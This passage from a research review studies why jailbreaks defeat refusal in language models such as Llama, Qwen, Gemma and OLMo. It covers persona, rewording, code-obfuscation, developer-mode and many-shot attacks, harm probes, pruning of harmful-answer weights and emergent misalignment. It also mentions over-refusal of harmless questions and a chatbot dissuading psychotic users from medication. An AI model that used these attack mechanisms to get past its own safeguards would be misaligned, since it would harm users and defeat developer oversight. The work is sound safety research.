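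In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after twenty. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, and the method worked reliably only from layer 36 onwards. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens within the request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens after the request. This pattern suggests that the model's early representation of the request contributes to the later refusal, so an attack that alters that representation could prevent the refusal.

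One worked example fits the view quite well. A jailbreak told Llama that it was running in a special developer mode, and the model answered a question about acquiring firearms illegally. Strengthening a concept that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code, both at layer 11, were together enough to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak both suppressed a harm-related concept and made the request resemble ordinary programming.

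But the harm-related concept was at a template token after the request, and Kumar and Ahuja call it a refusal concept associated with harmful prompts. The objection about token position therefore applies here too. At layer 3, where five changes were needed, most of them weakened concepts tied to harmless text. The last one, however, strengthened a concept that responds to harmless questions, which makes no sense on this account. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that concept. They also counted a refusal whenever the first word matched the model's original refusal, which is quick to check but sometimes wrong. Their results are good evidence that small changes can reverse a jailbreak, but weaker evidence about what those changes mean.

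### Three attacks with three different effects

Chua and colleagues avoided the problem of position by reading harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the prompt. They applied both measurements to three attacks that work in different ways: a persona, a rewording by a second model, and an obfuscation that presents the request as code. In Llama 3.1 8B, the successful attacks left three distinct patterns, and Qwen2.5 7B showed similar ones:

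| Input | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak is a clear case of recognition without refusal. The rewording and obfuscation jailbreaks support the view that recognition itself fails. Zhao and colleagues' objection can't account for these two results, because the harm measurement comes from the position they recommend.

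The rewording is still puzzling, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Chua and colleagues propose that an attack can succeed by suppressing either signal, which would mean that a refusal signal at the end of the prompt isn't enough on its own to make the model refuse. Models retrained to comply seem similar, since they also keep part of their refusal signal. Alternatively, the refusal direction at layer 27, a late layer, may pick up something related to refusal that doesn't determine whether the model refuses. In either case, the idea that a missing harm signal leads to a missing refusal signal, and therefore to compliance, fits the obfuscation but is too simple to explain the rewording.

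The choice of layer also affects the result. The harm and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27, so a study of only the middle of the network could easily have found one signal where a later layer shows two. Chua and colleagues found the same arrangement in five model families. But they left out optimized suffixes, so their three patterns don't cover the attack that much of the earlier evidence relied on.

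They then looked for both signals while the model was writing its answer. For the harm direction, they subtracted the average state over the first 32 tokens of harmless answers from the average for harmful answers. For the refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same requests. Under the persona and the rewording, both signals were strong and resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. So the model still registered harm once it was producing harmful text, even though the rewording had left almost no harm signal in the request, but the refusal signal came too late to change the answer.

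A harm signal during the answer does not show that the model had recognized the harm in the request. The answer is different text, and it usually states openly what the rewording had disguised. If the disguise had worked, we would expect the model to miss the harm in the request and register it in the answer. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, which favors finding a signal somewhere. The result matters more for defenses, because a monitor could catch harm during the answer that it had missed in the request.

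A low score under code obfuscation is ambiguous in a different way. It could mean that the model didn't register the harm, or that it represented the harm in a form the harm direction doesn't capture. The direction was computed from plain requests in AdvBench and ordinary conversations in UltraChat, and neither looks much like a harmful request hidden in a program. Chua and colleagues suggest adding obfuscated requests to the examples used to compute the direction, which would help distinguish these explanations.

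### Probes that learn wording instead of harm

The skeptical version of the view takes this worry much further. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets. They then trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from one of two other datasets, and tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes classified only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench as harmful, and results were no better for larger models.

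To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the requests with harmless ones and keep the grammar. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that reads harm should label the new requests as harmless. Most of the time, the probes still labelled them as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless requests, so that they no longer had the typical form of the harmful set, accuracy largely recovered. The results for AdvBench were:

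| Model | Original harmful requests labelled correctly | Harmful words replaced | Words replaced and request rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes had evidently learned how AdvBench requests are phrased. They had also learned to treat alarming words as signs of harm, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. Because probes can pass this test so early in the network, passing it is weak evidence that the model represents harm.

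These experiments undermine any claim based only on a probe's high accuracy, but they don't show that the models lack an internal representation of harm. Every request in AdvBench is harmful and every one in Alpaca is meant to be harmless, so a probe trained on the two can succeed by learning either harm or phrasing, and phrasing may be easier to learn. The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. But that test used the original datasets, so a model judging by phrasing could also have scored well. The requests with replaced words would have been a harder test.

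The skeptical argument also applies to the evidence that jailbreaks weaken recognition. A jailbreak changes the wording of a prompt, often drastically. If a harm score mainly reflects how harmful requests are usually phrased, it will fall when a request is rewritten as a poem or a program, even if the model still recognizes the harm. Someone who accepts the critique in full therefore can't use falling scores to argue that jailbreaks weaken recognition, and can say only that neither side has measured recognition.

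### Controls for wording

Some of the evidence partly controls for phrasing. Ball and colleagues built their direction from harmful and harmless requests with similar words and structure. Zhao and colleagues' classifier gave a harmless label to most of the XSTest questions that their models had refused, although these questions contain the same kind of alarming vocabulary that misled the probes. Their reply-inversion task adds causal evidence, at least in Qwen2, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only tracked phrasing would change the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

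More varied training data also helps. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on three newer open models, holding out one source of harmful prompts at a time. The probes' AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, was 93% for Llama 3.1 8B, 96% for Qwen3.5 9B and 74% for Gemma 4 12B, where 50% is guessing.

These results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable. David and Fomin's probes were trained on many more kinds of harmful prompt. AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off between harmful and harmless, whereas accuracy on a set of only harmful requests depends heavily on it. A probe whose scores all drop on a new dataset could label nearly every request as harmless and still score the harmful ones higher than ordinary prompts. A misplaced cut-off may therefore explain part of the collapse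 in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found, though it can't explain why their probes flagged requests that no longer contained harmful words.

David and Fomin, who work at a security company, also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to put the message in one of two classes. Reading the state at the end of this instruction raised AUC by up to about 4 points on average and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. In Gemma, the figure for held-out sources rose from 74% to 93%. In Llama and Gemma, meaningless class labels worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain there didn't come from words about harm in the instruction. They don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, and their results don't require it to, because attack prompts from different datasets may resemble one another in style as well as in harm.

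A stronger control would train the probe on pairs such as the bomb and the bread, where phrasing doesn't reveal which one is harmful, and then test it on pairs from other datasets. If the probe still worked, the wording explanation would be much less plausible. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe might still have learned specific harmful words, or the model might represent different kinds of harm too differently for one probe to detect them all.

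### A measurement that would separate the explanations

The view that jailbreaks weaken recognition can't explain every case, whatever the probes measure. Some models comply after retraining even though their harm scores on the same requests barely change. A prefill can't change what the model computes at the request's tokens, because the forced words come later. The persona attack also left the harm signal in place. The view is most convincing for attacks that reword or disguise the request, and it is doubtful as a general account of jailbreaks.

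To decide how far it extends, researchers would need to separate two effects of a jailbreak: a change in every prompt's score and a loss of the difference between harmful and harmless ones. They could take a harmful request $x^+$ and a nearly identical harmless one $x^-$, apply the same jailbreak $J$ to both, and calculate how much of the original difference in harm score $s$ remains:

$$\rho = \frac{s(J(x^+)) - s(J(x^-))}{s(x^+) - s(x^-)}.$$

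A value near 1 would mean that the jailbreak left the difference intact, even if the new wording lowered both scores, while a value near 0 would mean that the model no longer distinguished the two requests along the direction used to compute the score.

Researchers would need to choose carefully where to read the score. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't affect the state at the request's last original token, and $\rho$ there would be exactly 1 regardless of the suffix. A rewording may leave no original token to read. The fairest comparison would read the score at the last token of the user's whole message for every attack, and again at the end of the prompt and during the answer. It would also need a range of jailbreaks as wide as Ball and colleagues' 25, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. If $\rho$ were clearly lower when an attack succeeded than when the same kind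 of attack failed, weakened recognition would be the likely explanation for that kind. If $\rho$ stayed near 1 in both cases, the cause would have to lie between recognition and refusal.

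## The view that a shared representation of harm carries refusal to new requests

Developers can't write a training example for every harmful request, so a model's refusals depend largely on generalization. This view attributes that generalization to concepts learned in pretraining. A model trained on human writing already represents concepts such as theft, poisoning and deceit before anyone trains it to refuse. Post-training then links refusal to a general concept of harm, so the model also refuses new requests that it represents as harmful. If this explanation were complete, models would refuse every jailbroken request that they still represent as harmful, but they answer some of them.

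### Why good judgment might generalize easily

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues against the common worry that an advanced AI's abilities will extend to new situations further than its good behavior does. He starts from a conjecture in a paper on training with human feedback that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the model trained to produce answers that score well.

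Millidge's most relevant argument is about reward models, which developers often build by adding only a small network, or even a single linear layer, to the internal states of a large language model. If such a small addition can score answers well, those states must already contain most of the information needed. Millidge thinks models learn human values in pretraining with almost no extra work, because people write about them so much. He adds that language models are not obviously worse than people at judging whether situations are ethical.

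He also argues that judging is generally easier than acting. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Adults rarely mistake a bad outcome for a good one, but they have far more trouble working out what they want or getting it. He adds that a system unsure whether something is good will usually do fine if it assumes the thing is bad.

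Most of these arguments are about whether a system can judge well, but refusal also requires that the judgment control the answer. The advice to assume the worst is about conduct, but chat models don't reliably follow it. If they treated unfamiliar input as bad, they would refuse most requests that end in gibberish, and optimized suffixes would not work as an attack.

Millidge anticipates part of this problem. He warns that a reward model may have adversarial weaknesses that a more powerful model could find by optimizing against the reward model without restraint. Searching for a suffix that defeats refusal is similar, so the success of such attacks doesn't contradict him. He also admits that he doesn't fully understand how training instills values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits and partly from planning. This process is close to the step that fails when a model represents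 a request as harmful and helps anyway.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are optimistic in *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, who disagrees with them, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In the comments on Byrnes's response, Belrose explains that their arguments should hold for many kinds of AI, as long as developers adjust the system's internal workings directly rather than prompting it, or rewarding and punishing it from the outside. Applied to refusal, this would mean that training can connect the concept of harm to refusal inside the network.

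Pope and Belrose don't accept jailbreaks as a counterexample. They write that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", since people use them to make a model do what they want. This is a fair reply to someone who fears that models will escape all human control. But it does little to defend the inheritance argument, which is about whether the behavior the developer trained carries over to a new prompt, because that behavior hasn't carried over when a jailbreak works.

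### Understanding a value without acting on it

The main objection dates from 2013, before chat models, and is known by the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". A wish-granting machine could be intelligent enough to work out exactly what its owner means. It could predict that the owner would hate a result and still produce it, because its actions follow the goal its builders gave it at the start. If that goal only approximated what the builders meant, the machine's later understanding wouldn't correct it.

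In this form the objection assumed that programmers would write the goal by hand. A chat model instead gets both its concepts and its behavior from training the same network. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that pretraining plausibly gives models a human-like grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, but that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication but has talked some of them out of taking it.

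The version in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* is more useful for understanding refusal because it identifies a mechanism. On this account, an AI will easily predict what people want, but it will care about something that merely matched their wishes during training and will stop matching them when conditions change. The essay compares this to humans inventing birth control and ice cream. People understood how reproduction and nutrition work, but they were motivated by things that had once gone along with having more descendants.

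*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps competent behavior generalize much more than it helps aligned behavior. It argues that confusion about what supervisors want isn't the main obstacle. If so, better understanding alone won't be enough, and a model could represent harm perfectly while its refusals depended on another feature that accompanied harm in the training examples.

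### What training on one request does to another

A very simple model makes the disagreement precise. Suppose that a language model represents a request $x$ as a vector $\phi(x)$, and that a linear read-out turns this vector into a refusal score:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Developers train the read-out on a request $x_i$ with a target $y_i$, which is 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should answer. Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by a small step in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. For the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - f(x_i))^2$, that step is

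$$\Delta w = \eta\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\,\phi(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The refusal score of some other request $x'$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x') = \eta\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\,\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x').$$

The last factor is the inner product of the two representations. It is large when they point in a similar direction and zero when they are at right angles. If a language model represents a request about fraud and a request about poisoning similarly, training it to refuse the first also raises its refusal score for the second. This is the simplest form of the inheritance argument, and it is correct within this mathematical model.

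But the same formula implies that training a model to answer one harmful request lowers the refusal score of every request with an overlapping representation. This seems to happen in practice, since the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on a few hundred compliant answers also began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

The inner product also covers the whole representation, not just the part that represents harm, so two requests may overlap because of their tone, format or language. In a real network, training changes the representation too, and the inner product in the formula becomes that of the two scores' gradients with respect to all of the network's parameters. This makes the overlap harder to predict from the concepts that the two requests share.

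### An illustration with two coordinates

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first coordinate of each representation is harm and the second is a cue that accompanied harm in training, such as the blunt phrasing typical of benchmark requests. Every harmful training request has the representation (1, 2) and a target of 1, and every harmless one has (0, 0) and a target of 0. The model refuses when the score is above 0.5.

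Training starts with both weights at zero. The harmless examples never change the weights, because their representation is zero. Each update is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), and the updates stop once the harmful requests score exactly 1. That happens at weights of (0.2, 0.4), since 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

Suppose a jailbreak removes the blunt phrasing but leaves the harm unchanged, giving (1, 0). The score is 0.2, so the model answers. A harmless but blunt request, (0, 2), scores 0.8, so the model refuses it. A single badly weighted read-out therefore produces both harmful compliance and over-refusal, even though the harm coordinate is accurate in every case.

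Other weights would have fitted the training examples equally well, including (1, 0), which ignores the cue, but gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. If the cue has size $c$ instead of 2, the weights become $(1, c)/(1+c^2)$ and the jailbroken request scores $1/(1+c^2)$. With a cue of 0.5 the score is 0.8, so refusal carries over. Refusal fails only when the cue is larger than the harm coordinate.

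Adding two kinds of training example corrects the read-out. One is the request (1, 0), which the model should refuse, and the other is (0, 2), which it should answer. The only weights that now fit everything are (1, 0):

| Request | Representation | Score after original training | Score after adding both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, without the cue | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
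| Harmful, without the cue | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, with the cue | (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Either addition would have been enough here. If only the blunt harmless request were added, the model would learn to ignore the cue and would then refuse the jailbroken request without having seen one like it. Millidge's argument would lead us to expect refusal to carry over in this way, but this depends on examples that separate harm from the cues that usually accompany it. A real model has many such cues, and its developers may not know most of them.

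Probes can have the same problem. A linear probe trained with the same procedure to separate the original harmful examples from the original harmless ones also ends up with weights of (0.2, 0.4). It will label the jailbroken request harmless, and a researcher may conclude that the jailbreak weakened the model's recognition of harm even though the harm coordinate didn't change. A probe trained on all four kinds of request would detect the harm.

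### The same failure in other neural networks

Researchers have found this pattern in networks that classify images. A classifier may learn to identify an object partly from its background because the two usually appeared together in training. The object is the core feature, which determines the label, and the background is a spurious feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that such networks often learn both features, but that the final layer can give the spurious one too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small dataset in which the background doesn't predict the object, matched or outperformed more complicated remedies on standard tests.

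*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about one of those remedies, group DRO, a training method meant to improve a classifier's performance on the groups of examples where it does worst. Most of the improvement came from weighting the learned features better in the last layer, and little came from learning the core feature better. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep spurious features even after learning the core feature well, and that the last layer's weights on them stay stable, especially when the spurious correlation is strong. A model that learned early in training to associate harm with a certain phrasing might therefore keep relying on that phrasing after its concept of harm had improved.

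But the fault can also lie in the representation rather than the read-out. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows mathematically that ordinary training learns the core feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one. Otherwise the representation is poor, and training a new final layer on it helps little. The parallel with refusal is also loose, because a classifier's last layer is a small, known component, whereas the read-out for refusal is spread over an unknown part of a much larger network. These results make a misplaced read-out a plausible explanation of jailbreaks, but they aren't evidence that jailbreaks work that way.

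### Different harmful answers depend on the same weights

The best evidence for something shared comes from the answers that models give once refusal has failed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers to AdvBench requests from a jailbroken version of each model, and gave every weight $W_{ij}$ a score:

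$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model is more likely to produce the harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. The researchers pruned, or set to zero, the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

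In Llama 3.1 8B and in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers. In the smallest model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of eight billion weights. The models mostly kept their performance on general tests, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, and removing the weights ranked just below them reduced harmful answers less.

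Orgad and colleagues then searched for the weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed any training example that involved both. For almost every pair, pruning for one type of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of the other type. The weights found from different harms also overlapped considerably with each other, but barely with those for answering trivia questions.

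Even when the researchers disabled refusal and fixed the first words of the answer, the pruned models usually produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful content, so the effect isn't only increased refusal. Pruning was less effective against attacks that fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. It lowered harmfulness in Llama from 0.43 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt contained 256 exchanges, but didn't lower it when there were 16. In both Qwen models, harmfulness stayed below 0.05.

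These results support the idea that models don't learn each kind of harm separately. They are less direct evidence that refusal carries over to new kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues studied how models produce harmful answers, not how they represent requests, and they didn't train a model to refuse one kind of harm and test it on another. The shared weights might belong to a late stage of producing many kinds of harmful answer, even if the model represents the requests quite differently beforehand. Zhao and colleagues' steering results in Qwen2 point towards this arrangement, because the harmfulness directions differ between categories.

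The weights may not have harm in common, either. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The 14B Qwen model still answered most of them but apologized first in 73% of cases, which it had never done before pruning. Orgad and colleagues expected some spillover because models learn to refuse certain financial requests. The spillover suggests that the weights are tied to topics on which the model has learned to refuse, and that these topics include much harmless material.

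Orgad and colleagues also caution that removing the weights shows only that harmful answers depend on them, not that these weights are sufficient to produce such answers. A model reduced to only these weights stops working altogether, so the full mechanism must include general language abilities that many other tasks use.

A second experiment comes closer to testing inheritance, though of bad behavior rather than refusal. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues studied this using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Before fine-tuning a model on one domain, they pruned weights identified from another. This often reduced the spread of bad behavior, and the model could still learn the narrow behavior. Something shared therefore seems to carry the trained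 behavior to new requests. But pruning the weights for harmful answers didn't have this effect, so a different component probably spreads the misalignment.

### What survives when harmful answers are gone

If one mechanism handled everything to do with harm, removing part of it should damage recognition, explanation and refusal along with harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the pruned models whether a request was harmful and why. They also measured refusal of the plain request. The results for harmful answers, detection and explanation use fixed opening words, except where the table says otherwise:

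| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusal of harmful requests, no fixed opening | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |

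The abilities largely survived, but Llama called many more harmless requests harmful, and Qwen's explanations got noticeably worse. Without the fixed opening words, both models also refused nearly every request to explain a harm. Orgad and colleagues interpret refusal as a gate that can hide abilities the model still has. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, which suggests that the knowledge behind them had survived too. However, some of the restored answers resembled harmful content but had no usable substance.

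The weights for harmful answers, refusal, explanation and detection hardly overlapped, with a similarity of less than 0.033 on a scale where identical sets score 1. In Qwen, pruning the detection weights left much of refusal in place. The model then answered "no" whenever it was asked whether a harmful request was harmful, but still refused 81% of such requests and explained their harms well. It also answered "no" for harmless requests, so pruning may have removed its ability to answer "yes" without affecting its grasp of harm. The result may therefore not be a case of refusal without recognition, although it looks like one.

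That ambiguity affects what the result implies about jailbreaks, because a model could keep its internal harm signal and lose only the ability to report it. Removing weights for refusal also made detection less accurate in both models, and in Llama the researchers couldn't remove detection at all without damaging the model's general language ability. So the evidence counts against a single mechanism for all responses to harm, but it doesn't show that the separate abilities have no common source, since several read-outs could use one harm representation through different weights.

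### Separation increases with post-training

The simplest form of the inheritance argument gives pretraining the job of building the concept and post-training the job of attaching a behavior to it. Orgad and colleagues could examine this division of labor in OLMo-3 7B, because its developers released the model at successive stages of training. At each stage, the researchers measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than ten percentage points:

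| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | Reduction with fixed opening words | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 55% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The right-hand column shows that after fine-tuning on examples, pruning mainly strengthened refusal, and much of its effect vanished once refusal was disabled. After preference training, pruning disrupted harmful answers even when the model couldn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues suggest that post-training first installs a refusal gate and then concentrates the weights for harmful answers into a more separable set. They can't tell whether preference training caused the second change, and say that finding out would take a more controlled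 experiment.

Comparisons between other models fit this account. With fixed opening words and a stricter limit of five points on lost accuracy, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in its pretrained version. The pretrained Qwen models were an exception, with reductions of over 93%, but they already refused some requests, perhaps because their pretraining data contained examples of refusal. The separation also seems to depend on model size. In Qwen2.5 it was absent at 1.5 billion parameters and clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

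Post-training therefore appears to change the model's internal structure as well as add a behavior. This need not conflict with the finding in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that OLMo-3 represents moral content before post-training. The concept of harm in a request could form early, while the weights for writing harmful answers become separable from those for other abilities late. Comparing the training stages also doesn't show when different harms came to share weights, because sharing weights is a different property from separability. A pretrained model might use the same weights for every kind of harmful answer and also for most harmless ones.

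### Which premise the dissociation threatens

The inheritance argument assumes that a model applies the same concept of harm to a new request as to its training examples, and that its refusals depend on that concept. The persona attack on Llama 3.1 and the over-refusal of harmless questions both cast doubt on the second assumption. Rewording attacks may undermine only the first. If so, Millidge's claim that models judge well would be the weaker part of the argument, at least for disguised requests. Retraining undermines neither assumption, because a model retrained to comply with some harmful requests also complies with others, much as the argument predicts.

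The dissociation is a bigger problem for the claim that the read-out uses the concept of harm than for the claim that the concept is shared. But the read-out might use the concept and still fail to produce a refusal. In the illustration, the harm coordinate had a weight of 0.2, so it contributed to every refusal of a harmful request but was too weak to produce one alone. A model like that would have partly inherited refusal, and more varied training examples could strengthen the link. If refusal did not depend on the harm signal at all, examples that only improved the signal would not help, and training would have to build the connection first. Distinguishing these cases requires causal tests of what refusal depends on.

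## Whether refusal uses the harm representation that probes detect

When a model answers a harmful request while its internal states still carry a harm signal, the signal may have no effect on refusal, or other influences on the answer may outweigh its effect.

A rough formula makes the difference precise. Let $H$ be the strength of the harm signal and $L$ the log-odds that the model refuses:

$$L = b + \beta H.$$

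Here $\beta$ is how much refusal depends on the harm signal $H$, and $b$ covers everything else, such as the wording of the request. The link is missing if $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is positive, the model will still answer whenever $b$ is low enough. A probe measures only $H$, so to learn $\beta$, researchers have to change $H$ and see whether refusal changes.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives an example in which $H$ alone reveals little about how a model will answer. In four models, linear probes identified politically sensitive questions in Chinese with 94% to 99% accuracy, even for categories of question left out of the probes' training. The information was equally easy to read in Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B, but Qwen produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM answered accurately in 88%.

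### Most of the refusal direction is new in post-training

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson tried to find out which information refusal depends on. He first used the training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to study when that information forms.

For each of three datasets, he took the average difference between the model's states on morally loaded and neutral texts. The three resulting directions span what he calls the moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace's cosine similarity to its fully trained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Fine-tuning on example conversations then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages of training left it there.

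The refusal direction developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor in the pretrained model from harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was only 0.155, though this was above chance, since 95% of suitably matched random directions scored below 0.070. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into a stable form, but its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

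The contrast between 0.999 and 0.155 is somewhat unfair, because the first was measured between stages of pretraining and the second between the model before and after post-training. The moral subspace's similarity across post-training was 0.757, which is still far above 0.155, so the conclusion still holds. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports it with other models. Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, but a refusal direction computed from them has only a limited effect after post-training.

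Post-training therefore has to build most of the refusal mechanism, but the checkpoints don't show what post-training connects to it. The checkpoint results also concern moral content in stories and statements, which is not the same as harm in a request. In OLMo-3, the harm direction overlapped only partly with the moral subspace, so the early appearance of moral content is weak evidence about when the model learned to recognize harmful requests.

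### Why similar directions are poor evidence of a link

Measurements disagree widely on how similar the harm and refusal directions are, though one might expect them to be similar if refusal used the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, where both directions could be estimated, their similarity reached 76% to 97% of the highest value the measurement allowed. It also reports that harm stays readable when a model handles a request through a tool call, though along a somewhat different direction. Such estimates depend on the layer, the token and the example requests.

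The last token before the answer causes a further difficulty, because the model's states there vary along few dimensions. A standard measure of this is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If the variance is spread evenly over $n$ axes, the ratio equals $n$. At this token Reblitz-Richardson measured 14.7 in OLMo-3 and values between 8 and 15 in four models, although their states have thousands of dimensions.

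In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. At this token, each moral direction had between 0.40 and 0.47 of its length inside the span of the others, about the same as a random direction. Because the test can't distinguish moral directions from random ones at this token, it can't show that the refusal direction lacks moral content.

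Even a reliable similarity of zero between the harm and refusal directions would not settle whether refusal uses the harm representation. A layer can read its input from one direction and write its output along an orthogonal one, so that the second depends entirely on the first.

### Swapping content between matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson therefore used interchange patching. He wrote pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status, such as asking for help embezzling from an employer and asking for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. He copied internal content from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, and measured how far this moved the state before the answer along the refusal direction and along a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

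He repeated the copying but let through only the part of the content that lay along the $k$ leading directions of moral content. The transfer for a read-out $r$, either refusal or judgment, is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\Delta_r(k)}{\Delta_r(\text{full})},$$

where $\Delta_r(k)$ is the movement caused by the restricted copy and $\Delta_r(\text{full})$ the movement caused by the full one. A transfer of 1 would mean that those $k$ directions account for the whole effect. With 42 pairs for refusal, the results in OLMo-3 were:

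| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Judgment kept responding as Reblitz-Richardson copied more moral content, while refusal levelled off near 0.24. Copying only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions together, and copying random directions had almost no effect. He concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses a narrow harm signal and little of the wider moral content that the model uses for judgment.

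The 0.33 is the most informative number for the question of the missing link. It means refusal depends on the harm signal, so $\beta$ is not zero, but about two thirds of the difference in refusal between a harmful request and its harmless twin comes through some other route. Some of the rest may still be information about harm, since a single direction misses whatever is specific to one kind of harm, and some may be differences in wording that the pairing did not remove.

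The first row of the table is a good example of information that is present but unused. The leading moral direction captured 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, so a probe would easily detect it, but copying it barely changed either refusal or judgment.

### How secure the OLMo-3 result is

The difference between judgment and refusal is less certain than it looks from the two curves. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a difference of 0.21 in the share of the full effect that the moral subspace reproduces. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. He estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether there is one.

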